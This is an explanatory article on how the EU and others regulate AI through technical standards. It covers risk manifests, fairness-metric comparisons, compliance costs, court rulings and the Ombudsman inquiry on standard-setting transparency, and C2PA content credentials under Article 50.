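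Yoo wants developers to disclose where their data came from, what range of cases it covers and how much of it is synthetic, meaning generated by a computer. This helps buyers judge when a model will stop working. The property company Zillow, for instance, used an algorithm to find undervalued houses to buy, and lost over $1 billion after the pandemic changed the market in ways the algorithm's past data didn't reflect. Yoo recognises, though, that a full account of a system's defences would also help attackers.

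Yoo expects safety to follow largely from commercial interest. Companies don't want to build on unreliable components, and the company that sells the final product bears most of the liability. This should work well for defects that customers notice, such as a triage tool missing heart attacks, but less well when the harm falls on someone else. A rejected job applicant isn't the screening company's customer, and a person who gets useful help with a biological weapon has no reason to complain about the product. By making companies liable, the law can give them a reason to care about the people harmed in these cases.

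His treatment of acceptable risk also departs from the New Approach. He argues, sensibly, that an AI system's risks should be compared with what would happen without it, so that a self-driving car is judged against a licensed human driver, not a world without accidents. But he would have the standard set out what the upstream provider regards as acceptable and let users decide whether to adopt it, whereas under the New Approach legislators decide what protection the public gets.

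Yoo concedes that industry can capture a standards body, and that standards can suffer from races to the bottom and trade wars, but replies that government rules have the same problems. He adds that private bodies have generally produced better standards than governments, citing a 1986 study of compatibility standards in broadcasting and a 2001 book on bandwagon effects in high-technology industries. These works are relevant to file formats and interfaces, where the people who choose a bad standard suffer for it themselves, but they are much weaker evidence of how well private bodies protect outsiders.

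### A risk manifest for every system

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent proposal of this kind in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They want laws to define what AI behaviour is acceptable and technical standards to specify how companies demonstrate compliance.

Wasi and colleagues start from the premise that governments regulate the same AI systems in incompatible ways. The EU sorts systems into risk tiers and requires conformity assessments for the high-risk ones. China requires companies to register certain algorithms and undergo security reviews. The US has no comprehensive federal law, and the guidance from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, is voluntary. A company that sells one product in all these places may have to assess and document it several times, and the product may count as low-risk in one country and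 high-risk in another. Wasi and colleagues believe this hurts small companies most.

One proposal is that each AI system carry a risk manifest that identifies the system, its version and the companies responsible, and describes its intended uses, test results, known limits, security and monitoring. Another section would relate the system to different legal frameworks. Governments wouldn't have to agree on what is acceptable, because each regulator could apply its own thresholds to the same file.

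The paper focuses mostly on bias, energy and data provenance (where the data came from and what happened to it) because these recur in existing frameworks. In its rules, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Subject | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | At least one global fairness metric and one for subgroups | Reasons for choosing the metrics, use of proxies for protected characteristics, known limitations |
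| Energy | Energy per use in a standard test, with the hardware and method; energy of the final training run | Training emissions where feasible; energy spent on earlier experiments |
| Data provenance | Summary of sources, geographic scope and licences | Records that let auditors trace changes; checks for deliberately corrupted data |

The energy rules cover distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can look very efficient because someone else did most of the computing. Its manifest must therefore link to the larger model's manifest and training energy.

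Wasi and colleagues include a sample manifest for an imaginary tool that helps recruiters sort résumés. The developer trained it on public job advertisements and past résumés, and admits that people with unconventional educations are under-represented. Training took 42,000 kilowatt-hours, and the developer tested the tool on 50,000 examples. The manifest prohibits fully automated hiring decisions. If something goes wrong, the tool stops ranking candidates and only summarises their résumés.

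This is a lot more information about a model than the Model Context Protocol provides, and a buyer could use much of it. The sample has no test for dangerous abilities, which is reasonable for a hiring tool. A developer of a general-purpose model would have to put results from such tests in the broader fields for safety and misuse, and the paper offers no common metrics for those fields.

The developer signs the file digitally so others can detect later changes. Wasi and colleagues point out that a signature can't show whether the original test was fair, and want independent auditors to repeat the evaluations on the same data.

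### Did ISO 27001 make the GDPR work?

Wasi and colleagues rely heavily on the precedent of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018. They argue that it succeeded because companies could put it into practice through ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, and Privacy by Design, the principle that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start.

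The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure without giving a full list of measures. A company certified to ISO 27001 already has assigned responsibilities, access controls and a process for assessing risks, which very likely makes compliance easier.

But an ISO 27001 certificate isn't a certification under the GDPR. The GDPR has its own certification system, with criteria that data protection authorities approve, and a company with an ISO 27001 certificate gets no presumption that it complies. The standard also covers only part of the law. A shop that collects its customers' medical details without any legal reason to have them is breaking the GDPR even if it encrypts them and locks the server room, because the law also governs whether a company may collect data at all, what it may use the data for and when it must delete them.

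The history doesn't show that the standard caused the law's success either. By the paper's own dates, ISO 27001 came out in 2005 and spread through large companies over roughly the next decade, before anyone could enforce the GDPR. Companies had other reasons to adopt it, such as winning contracts. Wasi and colleagues don't compare GDPR compliance at companies with and without the standard, which would help show whether it made the difference. Their two references for ISO 27001 lead to other standards, ISO/IEC 5392 and ISO/IEC 42001. Privacy by Design is a weak example of a standard completing a law, because Article 25 of the GDPR itself contains the obligation.

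The paper also acknowledges that ISO 27001 governs how an organisation manages security, whereas a manifest has to describe how a product behaves, and an AI product's behaviour can change with new inputs. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) similarly criticises international AI standards for tending to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, when the AI Act is supposed to protect the people those organisations affect. For example, a bank that wrongly refuses a loan might lose a few euros in interest, while the applicant might lose a house.

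The New Approach is a better precedent for the AI Act. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act, unlike the GDPR, draws on product-safety law, where following a harmonised standard has a defined legal effect.

### Two perfect fairness scores

A manifest is supposed to let people compare systems, which is harder when each developer chooses its own fairness metrics, as Wasi and colleagues allow.

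Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A perfect selector picks the 70 qualified people. Its error rates are zero in both groups, so the gap between them is also zero. But it picks 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a selection ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

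Suppose a rival selector picks 35 people from each group. It takes 35 of the 50 qualified applicants from group A, and all 20 qualified applicants plus 15 unqualified ones from group B.

| | Perfect selector | Rival selector |
|---|---|---|
| Picked from group A | 50, all qualified | 35, all qualified |
| Picked from group B | 20, all qualified | 35, of whom 20 qualified |
| Share of qualified applicants picked (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 70%, 100% |
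| Gap between those shares | 0 | 0.3 |
| Selection ratio | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The first company can report the gap, the second can report the selection ratio, and a buyer will see two perfect scores. Asking for a second metric may not help, because the first company could add the difference in how often it picks unqualified people and the second could add the difference in selection rates, both of which are zero.

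The sample manifest has this problem within a single file. It measures gender bias by the gap in the share of qualified people selected (0.04, with a limit of 0.05) and age bias by the selection ratio (0.82, with a minimum of 0.80). The tool passes both tests, but a reader can't tell which it treats worse, women or older applicants. A regulator whose law depends on selection ratios also can't calculate one for gender from the figure given.

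Wasi and colleagues reply that no fairness definition is universally correct, and that developers must disclose which metric they chose and why, so auditors can see attempts to game the system. Neither metric is simply the right one. If "qualified" means "similar to people whom past recruiters hired", a perfect selector will repeat those recruiters' prejudices, and the selection ratio may be the only sign of it. But disclosing that two companies used different metrics doesn't make their results comparable.

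A better rule would require companies to report four counts for each group: qualified and picked, qualified and rejected, unqualified and picked, and unqualified and rejected. Anyone could then calculate either metric, provided that the companies tested the same applicants and defined "qualified" in the same way. If law sets the goals and standards set the methods, the law would still have to decide which metric matters and what score is acceptable.

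### Innovation and incumbents

Wasi and colleagues answer the objection that AI changes too fast for standards, which would be obsolete on arrival or lock in poor designs. They propose dividing the manifest into modules with version numbers, so that a committee could revise the bias rules without touching the energy rules. Major versions would appear every few years, with faster extensions for particular industries. They also want standards to specify results and let developers choose their methods.

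This is a reasonable design, and software developers work similarly. But the more freely industries add extensions, the less the manifests will have in common, and the paper itself warns that frequent updates would tire companies out. Versioning also doesn't resolve disagreements within a committee about what the next version should contain.

The other objection is that standards favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff. Wasi and colleagues reply that small companies already suffer more from incompatible sets of rules, and that one reusable manifest would be cheaper. They expect free software to generate the manifests and government buyers to create the initial demand. The argument holds only if regulators accept the manifest in place of their own forms, since otherwise it is one more document to fill in. Even a widely accepted manifest would save mainly on paperwork, because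 a company would still have to run the tests and meet each country's thresholds.

### What standards cost small companies

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations in the EU, with between 5 and about 4,000 employees, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000, and a medical technology company put certification alone at over €200,000. A fixed cost of €100,000 is €5,000 per employee in a company of 20 people and €25 in a company of 4,000.

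Most of those interviewed also thought that meeting a single standard, such as ISO 27001, typically takes 12 months, even with outside help. CEN and CENELEC were planning about 35 standards for the AI Act. Construction products have 1,004, but a company that makes bricks can ignore those for windows. An AI provider may need to meet a large share of the AI standards, because many of them cover different duties of the same company, such as risk management, data quality, logging and cybersecurity.

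These figures are rough because they are mostly forecasts, from a small sample, about standards that were late and unfinished. *Making digital regulation work*, which summarizes the study on the OECD's AI website, says costs for small and medium-sized companies start at about €200,000 a year, double the study's lowest figure. The authors also have commercial connections to the subject. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, an investment firm.

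The study doesn't separate the cost of the standards from the cost of the law, either. A company without a standard would still have to show that it complies, and Kilian and colleagues expect this to require expensive legal and technical opinions. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but didn't know which performance testing methods the authorities would accept. A good standard would save that company money.

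Experience with regulation seemed to matter as well as size. Established healthcare companies, which had already adapted to the EU's medical device rules, were more confident about meeting the deadline, while start-ups in previously unregulated fields were the most worried. Some companies thought the standards would help them win customers' trust.

Few of the companies took part in writing the standards, and several called the discussions one-sided. Kilian and colleagues say that large companies dominate the committees, and that big American technology and consulting firms often make up the majority. A committee like that can easily underestimate how hard it is for a company with no compliance department to meet a requirement. The study recommends fewer standards, free access to drafts and public money for small companies to attend. One EU programme, StandICT, had €2.925 million for European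 standards specialists over two years, but it wasn't aimed specifically at start-ups and small companies.

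## The case for writing the detail into binding law

Large companies dominate the standards committees. Start-ups are missing from them, and job applicants, patients and benefit claimants are mostly absent too, although the standards may affect them more. Critics of the EU's arrangement want elected legislators, or regulators who answer to them, to make the important decisions and write them into binding law.

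These critics care mainly about how much risk is acceptable, who has to bear it and what counts as discrimination. Few of them want a parliament to draft every test. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards-setting, wants standardisation to remain "a technical tool that follows political decisions".

### Political choices in technical form

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to look for fraud in 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. On a cautious setting, the system catches 600 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 500 honest people. On an aggressive setting, it catches 900 and wrongly flags 5,000. An engineer can measure these rates precisely, but measurement can't settle whether catching 300 more fraudulent claims justifies wrongly flagging 4,500 more honest people.

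The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm on claims for childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an essay in Just Security, an American online journal of law and security policy, argues that a published limit on errors could have forced the agency to correct itself earlier. That is plausible, but a limit on the algorithm's errors wouldn't have changed the very harsh repayments the agency also demanded.

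The essay's main argument is that when nobody has published such a limit, the company that built the system ends up setting it. A law might require "accuracy" or "human oversight" without specifying how much. The company then has to work out what the words mean, and it records its answer in its own compliance documents. If the system harms someone, a court will have little else to go on, so it will probably judge the company by the standard the company wrote in those documents.

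Just Security proposes judging any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to measure a company against something other than the company's own choices. The European drafts on accuracy seem likely to fail this test even once they are finished, because they let providers choose the metrics.

But the essay doesn't conclude that legislators should replace standards bodies. It recommends that lawyers and engineers draft legal provisions together, and that research funders pay for concepts both professions can use. It attributes the gap largely to a shortage of people who understand both fields, which affects parliaments as much as anyone.

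A further objection is based on EU case law. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice held that a European authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. Scholars have long debated whether harmonised standards break this rule. The usual defence is that standards bodies supply only technical detail, that companies can ignore it, and that the Commission decides whether to give it legal effect.

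This defence works well for the size of a toy part but less well for fairness. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, addressed the AI standards. She wrote that beyond settling technical detail, CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems.

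### Can governments write this kind of detail?

Title VII, the part of US civil rights law that covers employment, forbids hiring practices that create unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be or how an employer can justify one. In 1978, four federal agencies published guidelines to supply this detail. They covered how to compare pass rates, what gap should cause concern (the four-fifths rule), and what kind of study shows that a test predicts performance at work.

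The guidelines are a good model in some ways. Public officials answered both the political and the technical question, and anyone can read the result for free. But the guidelines aren't quite a detailed mandate, because they guide the courts without binding them as a statute would. Officials also haven't kept them current. The agencies wrote them for paper-and-pencil tests, and according to Just Security, neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Employers who use AI to screen applicants are therefore working out the missing details themselves, which official rules are supposed to prevent.

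Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, defined harm and "high-impact" systems only in general terms. A government department would have written the specific requirements later, without another debate in Parliament. Companies, unions, academics and civil society groups complained that they couldn't evaluate a law whose requirements hadn't been written yet, and the bill died in 2025.

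Moving the detail from a private committee to a ministry therefore answers only part of the objection. Officials answer to elected ministers, and people can usually challenge their rules in court, but the legislature still hasn't voted on how many false accusations to tolerate. If that choice is as political as the critics believe, the strongest version of their argument is that the legislature should make it in the statute.

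### How a dispute over crushed stone changed the status of standards

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as a private matter. The first, from October 2016, arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings had cracked. James Elliott Construction had built it on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the builder sued Irish Asphalt for selling it unsuitable material.

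The builder relied on a European standard for this kind of stone, which Ireland had adopted as a national standard. The case reached the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret the standard. The Court can interpret EU law, but CEN, a private organisation, had written the standard.

The Court decided that it had the power, because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had drafted it, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published its reference in the Official Journal. Publication gave the standard legal effect, because products that met it then benefited from the presumption of conformity.

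The Court also held that the presumption, which exists to help products move freely between EU countries, didn't settle whether the builder's stone was good enough under an Irish contract of sale. Harmonised standards are thus part of EU law, but following them is voluntary.

The ruling lets national judges ask the Court of Justice what a harmonised standard means. It also put pressure on the European Commission, since the Court had based its conclusion partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. The Commission says it responded with a new template for its requests to standards bodies and guidance for the officials who check the results. It also began to publish references to standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. The Commission lists its handbook on standardisation among these reforms, but the handbook's reference number dates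 from 2015, the year before the ruling.

In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons the EU is now revising its standardisation rules.

### The right to read a standard

If a standard is part of the law, people presumably have a right to read it. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish campaign group, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered tests for nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because free copies would hurt the standards bodies, which earn money by selling these documents.

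The EU's lower court agreed with the Commission in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024. EU law lets the Commission withhold a document to protect someone's commercial interests unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Court had already found that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It reasoned that under the rule of law people must be able to find out what the law requires, and that a consumer may need the standard to check whether a product complies. It concluded that this public interest outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests, so the Commission should have released the four documents.

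The Court ruled that the Commission must disclose a standard that is part of EU law to people who ask for it, which is less than putting every standard online. It didn't decide whether standards qualify for copyright. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have since said they embrace free reading access but want to keep their copyright. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation that would create free public repositories (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, still have to approve it.

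Free access to finished standards helps, especially for a small company or a journalist who wants to check a product against the rules, but it comes too late for anyone who wants to influence those rules. In April 2026, Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not taken a position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, which were the documents at issue in a complaint she was investigating.

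### The complaint about the AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, made the complaint on 16 July 2025. It concerned Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write AI standards, including those for the AI Act. The group argued that the Commission must make sure the people who write harmonised standards follow principles such as openness and accountability, because those standards are part of EU law.

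Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name the clients they represent. It also asked for public access to the committee's minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests among its members. The Commission already has similar rules for the expert groups that advise it on policy.

Anjinho opened an inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect internal documents, including a list of the committee's members and their employers. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it "is not responsible for the content" of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce that content. She found this statement hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

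In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Before drafting starts, it sends the standards bodies a formal request. It issued the request for AI in 2023 and amended it in 2025. During the work, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. Seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. They could attend meetings and explain the AI Act, but they couldn't vote and didn't draft the standards.

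In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. When a draft is finished, officials will check it against a list of criteria before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The criteria include whether its tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices. After that, the European Parliament or any member state can still formally object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

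In its reply, the Commission was much less accommodating about openness. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 ruling on access doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that releasing this material would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, and that it therefore had to refuse.

CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations. When participants pass on information that isn't in the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who else was in the meeting or whom those people work for. Outsiders can comment once a draft is complete, through a public enquiry that the national standards bodies run. The two organisations also say they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

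The Commission rejected the comparison with its expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. AI companies have an interest in AI standards, so this rule would exclude the engineers who know most about the systems. That is a good reason not to copy the ban on conflicts, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who the engineers work for. About disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's "business model".

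Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for writing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

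The decision weakens the claim that the Commission has neglected its duties. It has less bearing on whether the EU should have delegated these choices, because an ombudsman examines how an institution carries out the law, and here the law itself assigns the drafting to standards bodies. The Commission's review is also largely untested for AI. When the Commission replied to Anjinho, it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act.

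### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21 for its January 2025 report, *Bias Baked In*, and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society. The Commission holds no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. According to that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

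These results conflict, since a committee with 55% of its members from companies and consultancies has only 45% from everywhere else. The difference may come from the categories. A self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in one survey and as an independent in the other, even if a technology company pays most of their fees. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

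Outsiders can't easily check either figure. The survey results are on a password-protected online platform, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. This is a fairly strong argument for publishing affiliations, whichever figure is more accurate.

National bodies cast the formal votes, but people with time to write drafts and attend meetings hold much of the real power. An engineer who does this work as part of their job can do far more of it than a volunteer from a charity, so a headcount wouldn't show who has the most influence either.

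The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups, workers and small businesses. On average, it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, the Environmental Coalition on Standards €833,000, the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover their work on every kind of standard, from toys to cybersecurity.

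Although industry may dominate JTC 21, some of these groups have won important positions. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. The trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition mostly just follows the work.

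The Commission's October 2026 proposal would require standards bodies to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ. This would partly settle the argument by meeting much of Corporate Europe Observatory's demand about affiliations, although a consultant's name and firm may not reveal the client.

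The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation than it would require.

### Expertise, lobbying and the Commission's veto

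Defenders of standards bodies reply that governments lack the expertise to write this material. The Commission told Anjinho that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies will be the standards' main users. This is clearly right for much of the work, since an official who has never run a large AI system would struggle to specify which events it should log.

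But experts can supply the facts without making the decision. In the fraud example, engineers could tell legislators how many honest people would be accused at each setting, and legislators could then choose a limit. The Commission says that its AI Office, with help from its research centre, has enough expertise to review every AI standard. Checking a draft is easier than writing one, but officials who can judge whether a limit on errors protects people well enough could probably set such a limit themselves, with advice.

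Another reply is that companies lobby legislatures too, so moving a decision to parliament might simply move the lobbying there. Corporate Europe Observatory itself reported in 2023 on how technology companies had tried to weaken the AI Act.

The main difference is that outsiders can see more of what happens in a parliament. Members of the European Parliament vote on the final text in public, journalists know which party they belong to, and voters can remove them. On JTC 21, outsiders often can't find out whom a participant works for. But the Parliament and national governments settle most EU laws in closed meetings before those votes. A late-night compromise could also put a bad number into a law, where it would be harder to correct than in a standard.

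The strongest reply is that the Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard. It has already rejected a finished international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, because the standard's concept of risk and overall purpose differed from the Act's.

This veto works best when the law is clear enough to check a standard against. The Commission says it can't interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's essential requirements. If Parliament requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and doesn't define what that means, many different standards will comply, and officials will have little basis for preferring one that protects people better.

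ANEC wants clearer requests to the standards bodies and a permanent, multidisciplinary team in the Commission to assess the standards they produce. The Commission would keep final responsibility for making sure that standards respect EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The standards bodies would still do the drafting, but public officials would have more control over the values behind it.

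The AI Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. This is the closest the Act comes to letting public officials write the detail, but the Commission said in its reply to Anjinho that it had no plans to use the power at that stage. Its October proposal describes common specifications as a "targeted fallback". Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, warns that copyright questions about them are still unresolved.

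### Ethical disclosure by default

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology and law at Oxford, have proposed a way to use standards without letting the committees settle moral questions. Their 2024 paper, *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, starts from the observation that applying a word like "fairness" requires hard value judgements.

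A standards body could make those judgements itself. Laux and colleagues think this would lack democratic legitimacy, because standardisation is a technical discussion that tends to exclude the public. The body could instead write down a consensus that already exists. Laux and colleagues examined the history of one major standards organisation and found that it had usually done this. But a consensus can be wrong, and a standard based on one may make a product look safer than it is. Where no consensus exists, the standard will probably stay vague, and the system's developer or user will have to decide what fairness means. Just Security's essay describes much the same result.

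Laux and colleagues therefore want standards to require "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the value judgements to people with a better claim to make them in each setting. For a hiring tool, for example, the standard could require developers to publish the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, which are needed to compare fairness scores. An employer could discuss the results with staff representatives before deciding whether to use the tool, and a court could later apply the legal test for discrimination to the same figures.

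This suits standards bodies, which are better at specifying measurements than at deciding what a society should tolerate. It also suits the Commission's limited review, because officials can more easily check whether a standard requires a particular report than whether it strikes the right balance between groups.

But the plan depends on the people who receive the information having the power and the motive to act on it. A town council that wants to save money might read that a fraud detector wrongly flags thousands of residents and buy it anyway. The residents bear the harm, and publishing the error rate doesn't let them block the purchase. For risks that extend far beyond the buyer, such as help with making a biological weapon, it isn't clear who should decide locally. A binding limit protects people even when the buyer doesn't care about them.

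The committee also cannot avoid value judgements completely. If a standard requires reports to break down results by sex and age but not by disability, a tool that rejects most disabled applicants could look fair in its report. Legislators could reduce this problem by naming the groups and harms that every report must cover. The standards body would then work out how to measure them.

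## What a disclosure standard has to specify

A law can name the groups and harms that every report must cover and still leave readers with numbers they can't use. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that alert nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both makers report 95% accuracy. If 5 of every 100 patients on the ward develop sepsis, a tool that never sounds an alarm is also 95% accurate, because it is right about the other 95. A standard has to specify seven things before the hospital can compare the two tools.

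| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and version | Which release of which tool the report describes | The maker tests version 2 and sells version 3 |
| Fields | Which facts the maker has to report | The maker reports false alarms and leaves out missed cases |
| Definitions | What each term means | One maker counts an alarm as correct even if it sounds after the doctor's diagnosis |
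| Measurement method | Which patients the maker tests on, and how | One maker tests on intensive-care patients and the other on healthy volunteers |
| Proof of origin and integrity | Who issued the report and whether anyone has changed it | A reseller improves the score |
| Update trigger | Which events require a new report | The figures describe patients from five years ago |
| Access | Who may read each field | The hospital can't see the test results, or a thief can see how the tool protects patients' data |

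One good part doesn't make up for a missing one. A digital signature on an undefined number proves only who wrote the number down.

Weak definitions are the hardest gap to spot because the form looks complete. In a letter to the US health department, the California Department of Justice (2026) cited research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so their care costs less than that of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm failed to select many of them. A label reading "predicts medical need" would have hidden this problem, while "predicts healthcare costs" would have given a careful buyer a reason to ask questions.

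### How a generator signs an image

Disclosure standards are most developed for AI-generated images, where each disclosure covers a single file and the main fact to disclose is simple. The C2PA consortium's *Content Credentials* specification describes how a camera or image generator attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file.

Suppose someone asks a generator for a picture of a flooded town hall. The generator first writes some statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions, such as that AI made it and which program was used. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The calculation leaves out the manifest itself, as imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains, because attaching the manifest would otherwise change the hash. The generator then gathers the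 assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with its maker's secret cryptographic key.

Anyone with the right software can check the picture. The software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, then uses the maker's public key to confirm the signature. A trusted time-stamp shows whether the maker's credentials were valid when it signed the file. If every check passes, the viewer knows that a particular company vouched for these statements about this exact file.

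C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity and does not establish whether the statements are true, so viewers still have to decide whether they believe the signer. For example, someone could point a C2PA camera at a screen showing a fake image of the town hall flooded. The camera would sign an accurate record that it had taken a photograph, even though the flood was fake.

C2PA also addresses the update trigger in its implementation guidance, where it recommends a new manifest after each significant event, such as a file's creation or its export from an editing program. It advises against making manifests more often because each one needs a signature and extra manifests make checking harder.

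Programs that only need to read the record can use a simplified version. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* states that this version is "not independently verifiable", so if a website passes on only that version, its readers have to trust the website.

### What happens when someone uploads it

A watermark consists of tiny changes that the generator makes across the image, which people can't see but a detector can recognise. These changes survive moderate editing, whereas a hash no longer matches after any edit. But a watermark holds far less information than a manifest, often just an identifier that points to a fuller record. Detectors also sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there.

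The person who made the town hall picture downloads it with its manifest and watermark intact and posts it on a social network. The network shrinks the picture to save space and stores the new copy without the original's metadata, which included the manifest. Reattaching the manifest wouldn't help, because the smaller picture has a different hash. The watermark has probably survived, but it is useful only if the network runs the right detector and tells people the result. Otherwise, the picture looks to them like an ordinary photograph of a flood.

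In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description. One video is a small test, but it shows that content credentials achieve little when platforms don't pass the information on to viewers. C2PA can specify exactly how to read a credential's manifest, but it can't make social networks read it.

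### Article 50 and the EU's code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked and deepfakes to be labelled. Providers' marks must be machine-readable, effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission notes that users must also be told when they are dealing with a chatbot.

The Act doesn't specify a marking technique, so much of that detail comes from the voluntary code of practice. According to IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, the code calls for two kinds of mark: an invisible watermark, and metadata with a digital signature and, where possible, a time-stamp. Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs, which are records of their system's output that they can later compare with suspicious content.

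*Transparency of AI-generated content*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the code requires several layers because no single technique is currently enough to comply. The code also shows how firm each measure is by saying that signatories "will" do some things, are "encouraged" to do others and "may" do the rest. This is sensible for an immature technology, since the wording for a measure can be changed from "encouraged" to "will" once the measure works.

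Text is harder to mark than images. It has no pixels to adjust, and copying a paragraph into an email strips out the metadata. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes a draft of the code, says that providers could fall back on fingerprints or logs for text. Each provider can then recognise its own output, but a teacher who suspects that AI wrote an essay would have to know which provider to ask, or ask them all.

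The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets the criteria for signed metadata. A format that companies wrote for their own use has thus become nearly official in Europe without a vote by CEN or CENELEC. This helps viewers, who need only one kind of checking software. It also gives the consortium's members considerable influence over what a mark can record.

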